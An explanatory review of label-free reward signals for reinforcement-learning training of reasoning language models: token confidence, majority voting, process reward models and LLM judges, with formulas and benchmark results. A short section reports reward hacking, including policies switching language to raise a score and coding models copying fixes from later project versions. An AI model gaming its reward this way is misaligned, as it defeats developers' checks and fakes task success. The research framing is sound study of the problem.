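# Reward signals for training reasoning without ground-truth labels: token confidence, process reward models and LLM judges

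## Training a model to reason by reward, and what is missing without labels

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its outputs and making the high-scoring ones more likely. Since about 2024, AI developers have used it to make large language models better at solving mathematics and programming problems. The score, or reward, usually comes from comparing the model's final answer with one already known to be right, but for many problems nobody has such an answer. Researchers have tried three main substitutes: the model's own confidence in the tokens (words or parts of words) it writes, a second model that scores each step of a solution, and a language model that judges the solution as a whole. Researchers disagree about how far any of these can replace checking against a known answer.

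### The loop when the answer is known

*Tulu 3* (2024), which describes how the Allen Institute for AI trained a family of open models, gave the standard method its name, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model being trained, called the policy, receives a problem and writes a complete solution, called a rollout. A program extracts the final answer and compares it with a stored one, the ground-truth label. The rollout receives a fixed reward if the answers match and zero otherwise. The training algorithm then changes the policy's weights to make the tokens of rewarded rollouts more probable, and the process repeats with the updated policy. Most versions also penalise the policy for drifting too far from the starting model. For programming problems, the solution is checked by running the code against tests instead of comparing it with a stored answer.

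The label contains only the answer, so the policy has to happen to produce a correct solution before training can reinforce one. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in the industry for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI. Several said a task is worth training on only if the model solves it at least once in 64 or 128 attempts.

The gains can be large. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models*, compare DeepSeek-V3, which scored 39.2% on a set of hard competition problems (AIME 2024), with its reinforcement-trained relative DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which scored 71.0%. A handful of problem sets recur throughout this literature:

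- GSM8K: grade-school word problems with a number as the answer, 7,473 of them for training.
- MATH: school competition problems, 7,500 for training; MATH-500 is a 500-problem test set drawn from the rest.
- AIME: the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a much harder yearly contest whose answers are all whole numbers from 0 to 999.
- DAPO-17k: about 17,000 competition problems for training, each with a whole-number answer.
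- LiveCodeBench: programming contest problems, which a computer checks by running the submitted code on tests.

Accuracy on these sets normally means pass@1, the share of problems a single sampled solution gets right. Pass@k is the share that at least one of k samples gets right. To estimate it, researchers draw n samples per problem, count the c correct ones and compute $1 - \binom{n-c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$, the chance that k samples picked at random from the n include a correct one. With four samples and one correct, pass@1 is 25% and pass@2 is 50%.

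Training can improve one measure much more than the other. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), training with true answers raised the pass@1 of Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, from 14.3% to 23.4%, averaged over four competition sets. Its pass@128 rose only from 50.2% to 53.4%. Training mostly made the model more reliable on problems that the base model (the model before this training) could already solve occasionally.

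### GRPO, and why only differences count

The loop needs a rule for turning rewards into changes in the policy. Many label-free experiments use group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. An older algorithm, PPO, measures each rollout against the prediction of a separate value model, typically about as large as the policy. GRPO drops the value model and measures the rollouts against each other. For each problem it samples a group of G rollouts (64 in DeepSeekMath), scores them, and computes an advantage for each:

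$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Every token in rollout $i$ gets the advantage $A_i$. A positive advantage pushes the probability of those tokens up, a negative one pushes it down, and zero has no effect.

If four rollouts have rewards of 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.283, so the advantages are about +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. If the rewards are instead 0.51, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.49, the standard deviation shrinks in proportion and the advantages are the same. A difference of 0.01 from the mean, which may be meaningless, therefore changes the policy as much as a difference of 0.4.

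A scorer that overrates every solution to a problem by the same amount does no harm, because subtracting the mean score removes the excess. The score only has to rank the solutions to each problem correctly.

The drawback is that small, noisy differences in reward can produce large advantages. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), a paper on recommender systems, works out the extreme case, in which seven of eight rollouts have equal rewards and one is higher by the smallest possible step. That one gets an advantage of 2.47 and the others get −0.35, the same as when one answer is correct and seven are wrong. (The paper uses the sample standard deviation, which divides by G − 1; the four-rollout example above divides by G.) *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a matching result for the whole update. For a given level of noise in the reward, the error in the update is inversely proportional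 to how much the rewards in the group vary.

Right-or-wrong rewards mostly avoid this problem. A gap between 1 and 0 reflects a real difference if the check is sound, and when every rollout in a group is right, or every one is wrong, the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from that group. Confidence scores almost never tie, so four equally correct solutions will still get slightly different scores, and GRPO will promote some and demote others. The experiments in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* are consistent with this explanation. When the reward was a learned, graded score, removing the division by the standard deviation raised a model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general instruction-following, from 48.7% to 52.6%. On mathematics with right-or-wrong rewards, removing it made little difference.

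### Where the labels run out

Cost is the reason people give most often for training without labels. Barber and Denain heard that one training task with its grader usually costs $200 to $2,000, though that range covers simulated software as well as mathematics, where tasks are easier to make. They also cite an estimate of about $2,400 in computing per task during training. On those figures, labels are a real expense but not obviously the main one, so cost alone would be a weak argument for giving them up.

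A better argument for training without labels is that reliable labels become harder to get as models reach or pass human experts in a field, as He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*. There is evidence that this is already happening in physics. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists reviewed CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 problems in condensed matter theory written by other experts. They corrected the question or the reference solution in 29 of them and removed one. The measured accuracy of GPT-5.6-Sol, a leading model, then rose from 61.0% to 87.2%. CMT-Benchmark is a test, but a wrong reference answer would do more harm in training, because the model would be rewarded for the wrong answer and penalized for the right one.

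Some answers cannot be checked by a simple rule. Ansari and colleagues give the example of a problem about the tension in a rope around three balls. The model answered $P/(3\sqrt{6})$ and the answer key had $\sqrt{6}P/18$. The two expressions are equal, but the automatic grader gave the model zero. *DAPO* (2025) describes a dataset, DAPO-17k, whose problems were rewritten to avoid this. Where the answer was $(a+\sqrt{b})/c$, a language model changed the question to ask for $a+b+c$. Such rewriting works for competition mathematics but not for an essay or an open-ended conversation, and *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) lists creative writing and nuanced dialogue among the areas that RLVR does not yet reach.

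### What "without labels" can mean

*JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) defines label-free rewards as those that use no human ground-truth answers during training. This is the usual definition, and it covers two rather different situations.

In one, no labels enter the reward at any point. The clearest case is a policy that learns from its own confidence. Researchers still need labelled test problems to check whether the training worked.

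In the other, the training problems have no labels, but someone used labels earlier to build the scorer. DeepSeekMath, for example, trained its reward model on solutions that a rule had already marked right or wrong, then used the model's scores in GRPO. Such a scorer can grade new problems that have no answer key. How well it grades them depends on how closely they resemble those it was trained on, and on whether the policy keeps writing the kind of solutions the scorer has seen.

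In a third arrangement, a language model grades a solution against the reference answer. This is sometimes mistaken for a label-free method, but it needs a trusted answer for every problem. Ansari and colleagues used such a grader for their corrected scores. It is a sensible fix for the rope problem, because a language model can recognise when two expressions are equivalent. It is a more flexible way of matching answers, so it belongs with RLVR, not in the comparison of substitutes for labels.

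### The substitutes

Token confidence takes the least compute of the three signals, because the reward is calculated from the probabilities the policy already assigns to possible next tokens as it writes, without a second model. One popular version, self-certainty, averages how far each next-token distribution is from uniform, so a policy scores higher when it strongly favors some tokens over others. This relies on the assumption that a model tends to be more confident when it is right. Chen and colleagues warn that the reward amplifies errors where the model is confident but wrong.

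In majority voting, the policy answers the same problem several times, and the most common final answer is treated as correct. Rollouts that gave that answer receive a reward of 1, and the rest receive 0. He et al. group voting with confidence because both take the reward entirely from the policy's own output. Unlike confidence, voting needs short answers that a program can compare, so it suits mathematics but not most writing. Because the reward is either 1 or 0, voting also avoids the tiny reward differences that GRPO magnifies, but a wrong answer still receives the full reward if it is the most common.

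A process reward model (PRM) is a separate model that scores each step of a solution. Unlike a check of the final answer, it can identify the step where the reasoning goes wrong and withhold credit from a solution that reaches the right answer by bad reasoning. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, describe the main sources of its training data: people who mark steps by hand, stronger language models that mark them instead, and a sampling method that continues a solution many times from a given step and counts how often it reaches the known answer. Hand-marking and sampling both use ground-truth labels, so most PRMs still depend on labels, though these were collected earlier and for other problems.

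An LLM judge is a language model that reads a whole solution and grades it, or reads two and picks the better one. It can write out its reasons and grade almost any kind of text, including text with no final answer to extract. Chen and colleagues accept that an outside judge is less prone than confidence or voting to confirm the policy's mistakes. They object that its grades change with the wording of its instructions, that it passes its biases on to the policy, and that it takes a lot of computing.

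Developers can combine these signals. *PRISM* (2026) computes one advantage from a PRM and another from self-certainty, then takes their weighted sum. In its experiments, the policy learned to follow formatting instructions sooner with the confidence reward, while the PRM kept it from becoming overconfident.

### What divides the field

All of these scores are proxy rewards. Training raises the score, and the developer hopes that correctness rises with it. When the score rises without the quality it stands for, researchers call it reward hacking. In one experiment in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, the reward favoured solutions with unusual word sequences, and the policy often raised its score by switching to another language or commenting on how hard the problem was. Models can also hack rewards based on real checks. Barber and Denain mention coding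 models that looked up the fix in later versions of the same software project, and the people they interviewed ranked resistance to hacking as the most important quality of a training task.

A score must first track correctness on a fixed set of solutions, but it must also keep doing so as the policy changes. Training moves the policy towards whatever the scorer rewards, so a score that picks out good solutions at the start may be useless after a thousand updates. He et al. saw the majority-vote reward keep climbing while true accuracy fell, a pattern known as collapse. They conclude that it is safer in the long term to rely on checks that do not depend on the policy, such as compilers and proof checkers. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, are more hopeful about voting. They argue that wrong votes do little damage as long as the mistakes on different problems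 do not all push the policy the same way. Even in their experiments, though, training on true answers did better.

Training may only make the policy more reliable at giving answers it could already produce some of the time. In that case pass@1 will rise but pass@k may not, and the policy will have learned little that is new. Liu and colleagues describe it as an open debate whether even RLVR with true answers does more than this, so a label-free reward that matches RLVR may be matching a modest gain.

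Most of the experiments are in mathematics, where answer keys exist and researchers hide them from the policy. The keys make success easy to measure, but substitutes are needed most where no key exists, and good results on competition problems may not carry over. The signals also differ in how much compute they need. Confidence and voting add almost none, because the rollouts already provide token probabilities and GRPO already samples a group of solutions for each problem. A PRM has to process every solution, and a judge that explains its grades has to generate an explanation for each one.

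## The case for the model's own confidence

A base model often solves a problem on some attempts and fails on others. If it tends to be more confident on the attempts that succeed, then rewarding confidence should make success more common without anyone supplying the correct answer. Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) make this assumption about reasonably capable models in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*. They think many pretrained models can already reason better than their ordinary output suggests, and that training on confidence brings out this ability.

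Computing a reward from the model's own confidence takes almost no extra computation. Every token contributes to the reward, whereas checking the final answer gives one verdict per solution. The same reward works for computer code and free-form text because no program has to find the final answer and compare it with another.

Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, trace the idea of training a model on its own confidence to Tent, a method that adapts a classifier to unfamiliar data by making its predictions less uncertain. For language models, some of the early evidence came from picking the best of several finished solutions. Kang, Zhao and Song proposed self-certainty in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty* (2025) and found that it separated right solutions from wrong ones better than the other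 confidence measures they tried. They explain that an early mistake lowers the model's confidence in later steps, even if those steps contain no further errors, and so lowers the average over the whole solution.

### Five ways to measure confidence

He and colleagues describe five confidence scores that researchers have used as rewards. Suppose the policy writes a solution of $T$ tokens, $y_1,\dots,y_T$, from a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, and gives token $j$ probability $p_t(j)$ at position $t$.

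- Self-certainty is the average divergence of the next-token distribution from the uniform distribution $U$, which gives every token the same probability: $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \mathrm{KL}(U\,\|\,p_t) = -\frac{1}{TV}\sum_t\sum_j \log\big(V\,p_t(j)\big)$.
- Token entropy measures how spread out the distribution is: $H(p_t) = -\sum_j p_t(j)\log p_t(j)$. The reward is the average entropy with a minus sign, so less spread earns more.
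- Average log-probability uses only the tokens the policy actually wrote: $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \log p_t(y_t)$.
- Sequence probability multiplies the probabilities of those tokens: $\prod_t p_t(y_t)$.
- The top-two gap is the probability of the likeliest token minus that of the runner-up, averaged over positions. One method, RLSF, averages it over the final answer only.

A four-token vocabulary shows how self-certainty and entropy differ. With probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, self-certainty is $-\frac{1}{4}(\ln 2.8 + 3\ln 0.4) = 0.43$ and entropy is $-(0.7\ln 0.7 + 0.3\ln 0.1) = 0.94$. The table adds a more confident distribution and one split between two tokens.

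| Next-token probabilities | Self-certainty | Entropy | Log-probability of a top token | Top-two gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.43 | 0.94 | −0.36 | 0.60 |
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 2.08 | 0.17 | −0.03 | 0.96 |
| 0.499, 0.499, 0.001, 0.001 | 2.42 | 0.71 | −0.70 | 0.00 |

All the measures rate the second distribution as more confident than the first, but they differ on the third. Self-certainty ranks it highest, although the probability is evenly split between two tokens, because the formula gives every token in the vocabulary equal weight and the other two of the four are almost impossible. Real vocabularies are far larger (about 150,000 tokens for Qwen2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba), so self-certainty mostly reflects how little probability the model gives to unlikely tokens. Entropy and the top-two gap indicate more confidence when the probability is concentrated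 on one token, though the gap ignores everything below second place.

Self-certainty, entropy and the gap also don't depend on which token the policy draws, but the other two measures do. For example, if the policy draws one of the 1% tokens in the second row, the log-probability at that position is −4.61 instead of −0.03.

Sequence probability also favours short solutions, because each extra token multiplies the total by a number no greater than one. At 0.99 per token, a 100-token solution has a probability of 0.37 and a 300-token solution 0.05. Dividing the log-probability by length creates the opposite incentive, since a policy can raise its average by adding predictable text. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) saw both effects in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*. A model trained on the raw log-probability wrote ever shorter solutions and lost accuracy, while one trained on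 the length-adjusted version wrote ever longer solutions until training became unstable. They chose self-certainty partly because earlier work had found it less prone to favour length.

### Self-certainty against true answers

Zhao and colleagues' method, Intuitor, is GRPO with self-certainty in place of the correctness check. The self-certainty scores come from the current policy. When the researchers used a frozen copy of the base model to compute them instead, the policy learned to inflate its score within about 100 updates.

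The main experiments used two small base models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-3B, and the training problems of MATH. Each update used 128 problems with seven rollouts per problem, and training lasted 58 updates, or about one pass through the data. The comparison runs used GRPO with true answers and the same settings. The team later trained 7B and 14B models, also for about one pass. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. In CRUXEval-O, a model predicts what a short Python function returns.

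| Model and reward | GSM8K | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B before training | 67.3 | 54.4 | 9.3 | 23.6 |
| with true answers | 82.6 | 63.6 | 8.5 | 34.1 |
| with majority vote | 82.0 | 63.6 | 8.6 | 29.9 |
| with self-certainty | 79.2 | 61.2 | 15.3 | 41.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B before training | 55.3 | 63.6 | 2.6 | 17.8 |
| with true answers | 82.9 | 75.0 | 20.0 | 53.8 |
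| with self-certainty | 87.3 | 75.0 | 19.0 | 57.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B before training | 75.1 | 67.4 | 22.0 | 49.1 |
| with true answers | 91.7 | 75.8 | 29.6 | 52.0 |
| with self-certainty | 92.3 | 77.0 | 30.0 | 56.0 |

In mathematics, training on self-certainty worked nearly as well as training on true answers for the 3B model, and as well or better for the larger models. On MATH-500, the 3B model trained on self-certainty solved 12 fewer of the 500 problems. Increasing the rollouts per problem from seven to 14, a routine change of settings, had a bigger effect, raising Intuitor's score from 61.2% to 64.4%.

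The timing of the gains fits the claim that training on confidence draws out existing ability. After ten updates, the 3B model had reached 61.8% on MATH-500 with self-certainty, against 59.6% with true answers. Over the remaining 48 updates, the self-certainty run did not improve on that score, while the run with true answers climbed to 63.6%. In a more extreme case, the 1.5B model's GSM8K score rose from 0.2% to 71.1% with self-certainty (74.7% with true answers). It had scored so low before training because it answered chat-style prompts with repetitive gibberish. A model cannot learn grade-school arithmetic from its own confidence in 58 updates, so it must already have had that ability, and most of the gain came from learning to respond properly to the prompt.

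The code results drew more attention because the models had trained only on mathematics. The 3B model's score on LiveCodeBench rose by about two-thirds when the reward was self-certainty and fell slightly when it was based on true answers. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because self-certainty covers the whole solution, which encourages the model to explain its reasoning. In their samples, the Intuitor model plans in words before it writes code, while the model trained on true answers sometimes returns only the placeholder comment from the prompt.

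This is weak evidence that confidence generalises better than correctness. The advantage on LiveCodeBench disappears in the 7B and 14B models. In the 3B model, it depends on the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Without that penalty, Intuitor scored 8.1%, below the untrained model. The researchers did not tune the settings separately for either method, so a different penalty might also have helped the run that used true answers. They also trained the 3B model on 3,200 programming problems without tests. It again scored 15.3% on LiveCodeBench, so the reward works where there is no answer to extract, but training on code helped no more than training on mathematics.

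Models from other developers also improved. On MATH-500, Meta's Llama3.2-3B-Instruct went from 43.6% to 47.6% with self-certainty and 49.4% with true answers. OLMo-2-7B, from the Allen Institute for AI, went from 30.2% to 37.2% with self-certainty and 37.4% with true answers. The base version of the Llama model stayed near zero, probably because it had never learned the chat format. The larger Qwen models needed a simpler prompt and a lower learning rate, because under the original settings they finished a problem and went on to an unrelated one.

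Another experiment suggests that training on confidence before training on labels could help. A pass of self-certainty training followed by a pass with true answers brought the 3B model to 67.2% on MATH-500, compared with 64.4% for two passes with true answers. Averaging the advantages from the two rewards in a single pass did slightly worse than using true answers alone. All of these runs are short, and confidence rewards have done worse in longer ones.

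### Lower entropy as the reward

Agarwal and colleagues trained on far more problems, 35,000 in mathematics and 25,000 in programming, and tested two versions of the reward. One was the logarithm of the sequence probability, which still allows several approaches to a problem as long as each is likely. The other was the negative of the total token entropy, which pushes the policy to concentrate its probability on a few tokens at every step. They expected the second to suit long chains of reasoning, where a model can go off track.

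The token version performed about as well as training with true answers. It raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average score on five mathematics tests from 24.9% to 42.9%. GRPO with true answers reached 42.1%, and RLOO, a similar algorithm that compares each rollout with the average of the others, reached 43.9%. On two programming tests, the token version averaged 27.0%, GRPO 25.4% and RLOO 27.5%. Every run used early stopping, keeping the version of the model that did best on a separate validation set. Early stopping matters for a reward that helps at first and does harm later, but choosing the stopping point usually requires some labelled problems.

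Agarwal and colleagues also looked for cases where the assumption fails. Training with true answers raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 40.6% to 52.0% on MATH-500, but the better of the two entropy rewards raised it only to 41.6%. They attribute the smaller gain to the starting model's weaker mathematical reasoning, which makes its confidence less informative. On a task where the model predicts a person's values from their earlier statements, entropy training raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 65.9% to 66.3% at best. High confidence on this task may only reflect what people in general tend to think.

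Prabhudesai and colleagues based the reward on average token entropy and called the method RENT. To test whether it merely taught models to put answers in the required format, they also trained the same models with a reward for correct formatting alone. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 11.0% on AIME 2024 before training, 15.6% with the format reward and 27.0% with RENT. On MATH-500, the scores were 76.2%, 77.4% and 82.3%. Formatting explains only a small part of the gain for that model.

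The results on GSM8K are less encouraging. It was the only benchmark on which RENT trained and tested on different problems; on the others, the models trained on the test questions without seeing the answers. For five of the six models, RENT scored within a point of the format reward. Four of those five scored at least 85% before training, so they had limited room to improve. The sixth, Mistral-7B-Instruct, rose from 38.1% to 49.2% with RENT and to 39.3% with the format reward.

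*One-shot Entropy Minimization for Language Model Reasoning* reports substantial gains in mathematics, logic and coding from training a model on a single unlabelled problem for about ten updates. The researchers had pretrained the 7B model from scratch on data with test problems removed, so the gains are unlikely to come from memorised answers. Since a model can learn almost nothing from one problem without its answer, this result is good evidence that the model already had the ability. It also suggests that more unlabelled problems may add little.

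### Agreement between solutions

Majority voting rests on a similar assumption but measures confidence by how often the policy gives the same answer. In *TTRL* (test-time reinforcement learning), Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) sampled 64 solutions per problem, took the most common answer as the label, and trained on 32 of the solutions.

TTRL raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024 and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the score fell from 29.1% to 27.7%. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rose from 48.6% to 63.7% on MATH-500, a much better result than it got from entropy training, although the two experiments used different training problems. TTRL trains on the test questions themselves, making 80 passes over the 30 AIME problems, so these figures do not measure performance on new problems. The 7B model also improved on benchmarks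 not used in its TTRL training.

TTRL can raise a model's accuracy well above that of the original model's majority vote, even though the vote supplies the labels. On AMC, a set of problems from an easier contest than AIME, a 1.5B model's average accuracy after training was more than 20 points higher than the accuracy of its initial majority vote. The vote improves along with the policy, so later labels are better than earlier ones.

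Zuo and colleagues also tried to explain why training works when the vote is usually wrong. At the start of the AIME run, the majority answer was correct for only 37% of problems, yet 92% of the individual rewards were correct. A wrong answer that loses the vote still correctly receives zero, so more rewards are correct when the mistakes are more scattered. Suppose the true answer is 12 and ten rollouts give 7, 7, 7, 3, 5, 8, 9, 20, 31 and 12. The vote picks 7, so the three rollouts that gave 7 are wrongly rewarded and the one that gave 12 wrongly receives nothing, but the other six correctly receive zero.

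The 92% figure makes the method look better than it is, however. The untrained model got about 13% of AIME attempts right, so a rule that gave every rollout zero would have been roughly 87% accurate and taught the model nothing. In the example, GRPO reinforces only the three wrong 7s, and correct zeros elsewhere do not undo that. Wilson and colleagues offer a better explanation of why the damage stays small, arguing that wrong votes on different problems need not push the policy in the same direction.

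Voting also depends on what the model can already do. Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B separately on each difficulty level of MATH-500. It gained 45 points on the easiest problems and 17 on the hardest. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that there is still no formal account of when a model's self-generated labels are reliable.

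### Confidence in the answer alone

A model's confidence in most tokens of a solution is a poor guide to whether the solution is right. The model may give "so" and "therefore" similar probabilities without any uncertainty about the mathematics, and it may copy out the question with near certainty and then misread it. If a solution has 300 tokens and the answer takes up three, those three carry only 1% of the weight in the average. The policy also has all its working in context when it writes them. Prabhudesai and colleagues compared confidence in different parts of the response and found that confidence in the last few tokens correlated most strongly with accuracy, while confidence in early tokens showed little correlation.

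Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence as a Reward*, built a scorer on this principle. Confidence-as-a-Reward, or CRew, scores a solution by the mean probability the model gives to the tokens of its final answer. They tested it on RewardMATH, where a scorer has to pick the one correct solution out of ten, so guessing scores 10%. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the scoring model, CRew picked the correct solution 27.1% of the time. Perplexity, a standard measure based on the average log-probability of the whole solution, picked it only 2.1% of the time with the same model. This is well below chance, so perplexity systematically ranked wrong solutions above the correct one.

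CRew also did well against trained reward models, though it needed no training itself. It reached 40.2% with a 32B model, compared with 37.3% for the best trained reward model and 20.3% for the best PRM, but the 32B model is considerably larger than most of the other models in the comparison. Across eight Llama and Qwen models, those that were better at mathematics also tended to be better at scoring solutions, with a correlation of 0.83.

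On MATH-500, Du and colleagues compared CRew only with other methods that need no training. Choosing the most confident of 16 solutions gave 72.2%, against 55.8% for perplexity, 64.0% for an LLM judge and 67.4% for asking the model whether the solution was correct. The judge was a weak baseline, because it was the same 7B model prompted to rate general helpfulness from 0 to 5. For short answers, agreement among the solutions was a much more useful signal than confidence. A plain majority vote scored 78.2%, and weighting the votes by confidence raised that only to 79.2%.

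Scoring the answer alone has drawbacks. CRew has to locate the answer, so it suits problems with a definite one, as its creators acknowledge. If the answer merely repeats the last line of the working, the model will be nearly certain of it whether it is right or wrong. Du and colleagues tested CRew on finished solutions but did not use it as the reward in reinforcement learning. Another of their experiments gives a reason for caution about doing so. When they trained a Llama model only on correct solutions, it learned more from those with the lowest confidence than from those with the highest.

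A second method, CRew-DPO, does train the model, but it needs ground-truth labels. It samples 30 solutions per problem, uses the known answers to sort them into right and wrong, and keeps the pairs with the largest difference in confidence. It then applies direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the better solution in each pair more probable relative to the worse one. After two rounds, the 7B model's result on RewardMATH, which tests how well a model scores solutions, rose from 27.1% to 38.7%. Its accuracy at solving MATH-500 problems rose from 71.2% to 75.0% in the first round, then fell to 71.4% in the second.

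### Combining the measures

A reward could use both agreement and token confidence if each carries some information. *Rewarding the Journey, Not Just the Destination* (Xing, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a reward, COMPASS, which builds on TTRL. Xing, Liu and colleagues found that the top-two gap is larger and steadier in correct solutions than in incorrect ones. COMPASS therefore gives each solution a voting weight of $c_i = \exp(-\mathrm{std}_t\, g_{i,t})$, where $g_{i,t}$ is the gap at token $t$ of solution $i$. The answer with the greatest total weight, $a^*$, becomes the label. The weight depends only on how steady the gap is, so a solution whose gap is consistently small can also get a high weight.

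The reward for a solution with answer $a_i$ has two parts:

$$R_i = S\cdot \mathbf{1}[a_i = a^*] + \sum_t w_t\, g_{i,t}, \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{h_t}}{\sum_s e^{h_s}}$$

The first part rewards agreement with the label. It is multiplied by $S$, the "credibility", which is the highest confidence among the solutions that gave the winning answer divided by the highest confidence among all solutions. The second part rewards decisive steps and gives more weight to tokens where the entropy $h_t$ is high, on the theory that a firm choice means more when several options look plausible.

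In a worked example from the paper, the answers 204 and 36 received three votes each, and the weights broke the tie correctly, by 2.455 to 2.414. The most confident solution gave a third answer, which was wrong. The credibility $S$ was 0.824/0.840, or 0.98, so it reduced the reward by only 2%. Under GRPO, even a large reduction would have had no effect by itself, because $S$ is the same for every solution to a problem and dividing by the standard deviation cancels it. $S$ matters only because it changes the balance between the two parts of the reward. When every solution gives the same answer, the first part is equal for all of them, and GRPO magnifies any small differences in the second part.

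COMPASS did slightly better than TTRL in most of the tests. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 18.3% on AIME with COMPASS and 15.8% with TTRL, and 73.1% and 72.4% on MATH-500. Qwen2.5-7B, with about a fifth of TTRL's original training, scored 23.5% and 20.0% on AIME, and 76.9% and 76.6% on MATH-500. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so the differences on it amount to about one problem. With Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the smallest model, COMPASS did worse on AIME, scoring 3.5% to TTRL's 6.7%. Xing and colleagues suggest that such a weak model is uncertain because it is confused, and that rewarding decisiveness at those moments reinforces its mistakes.

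## The case for scoring each step

A policy can reach the right answer even if it applies an invalid rule or makes two mistakes that cancel out. A process reward model (PRM) can catch such errors because it scores each step, whereas token confidence, majority voting and checks of the final answer do not show which step is wrong.

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured how often correct answers come from faulty reasoning. Annotators with doctoral-level training in mathematics looked for the first wrong step in solutions by 12 open models to problems from GSM8K, MATH and two harder sets, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Among solutions with correct final answers, they found errors in 3.5% on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH. Rewarding those Omni-MATH answers would have reinforced flawed solutions about half the time. The models date from 2024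 or earlier, and the annotators counted a missing justification as an error, so the figure for current models may be lower. The rise with difficulty is still a good reason to check the steps.

A second argument is that step scores can provide more information about failed solutions. As Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) point out in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, most attempts at a hard problem contain a mistake somewhere, so one more "wrong" label teaches a model little. If a ten-step solution goes wrong at step eight, a check of the answer gives GRPO a single low reward, and every token gets the same negative advantage, including those in the seven sound steps. Step scores could credit the first seven steps and penalise the eighth. Pan and colleagues describe the difference by when the reward arrives. An outcome reward is zero at every token except the last, while step rewards assign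 a value $R_k$ to the final token of each step $k$, and the policy learns to maximise their sum, $\sum_k R_k$.

Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether step labels produce a better scorer by comparing a PRM with an outcome reward model, which predicts only whether the whole solution is correct. Both were versions of GPT-4. The PRM picked a correct solution from 1,860 candidates for 78.2% of MATH-500 problems, beating both the outcome model and majority voting. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 candidates each, the PRM's choices were correct 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the outcome model and 61.3% for voting.

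The team had trained the two large models on different solutions, so it ran a fairer comparison with smaller ones. It used the large PRM to label a shared set of solutions, then trained each small model on the PRM's step labels, the PRM's verdicts on whole solutions, or checks of the final answer. Step labels gave the best results at every amount of data. The team did not train a policy with any of these scorers, so the experiments show only that step labels help a scorer choose among finished solutions.

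### Two meanings of a step score

For Lightman and colleagues, a step's score is the probability that the step is correct. Other PRMs estimate the probability that a solution will reach the right answer if continued from that point, which is called a value in reinforcement learning. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan et al., 2026) draws this distinction and uses the first meaning.

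A correct step can have low value, for example when a policy correctly expands a long expression in a problem it almost never finishes. If it writes 7 × 8 = 54 but recalculates properly two lines later, the wrong step can still have high value. Value also depends on which model continues the solution, since a stronger one will recover from more mistakes.

*Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2024) rewards the change in value, meaning the chance of success, from one step to the next. If the value is 0.5 at the start, 0.75 after the first step and 0.25 after the second, the rewards are +0.25 and −0.5. A good first step earns credit only once, whereas using the raw values as rewards would keep rewarding later steps that added nothing.

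Even correctness can be hard to judge from the steps so far. Reasoning models often try an approach, notice that it fails and turn back. A PRM that reads only up to the current step may treat the attempt as an error. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *GPRM* by also showing their PRM the rest of the solution. It then misplaced the first error in 15.7% of cases, down from 37.6%. In reinforcement learning, the later steps are available once a rollout is complete, but a search that scores partial solutions would have to generate them first.

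### Where the labels come from

Lightman and colleagues paid people to mark steps as positive, negative or neutral. Their dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 MATH problems. Labellers stopped at the first error, after which correctness becomes ambiguous because a step can follow validly from a wrong number. To make the labels more useful, the team mostly chose solutions that its latest PRM rated highly but whose final answers were wrong. It estimated that this kind of selection reduced the number of labels needed by a factor of about 2.6. The selection relied on known answers, which the labellers could also see.

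Experts also disagree about where a solution to a hard problem goes wrong. Zheng and colleagues gave their annotators reference solutions and kept only cases where three of at most five annotators agreed. The first three annotators had agreed on only 47.8% of the flawed Omni-MATH solutions that remained.

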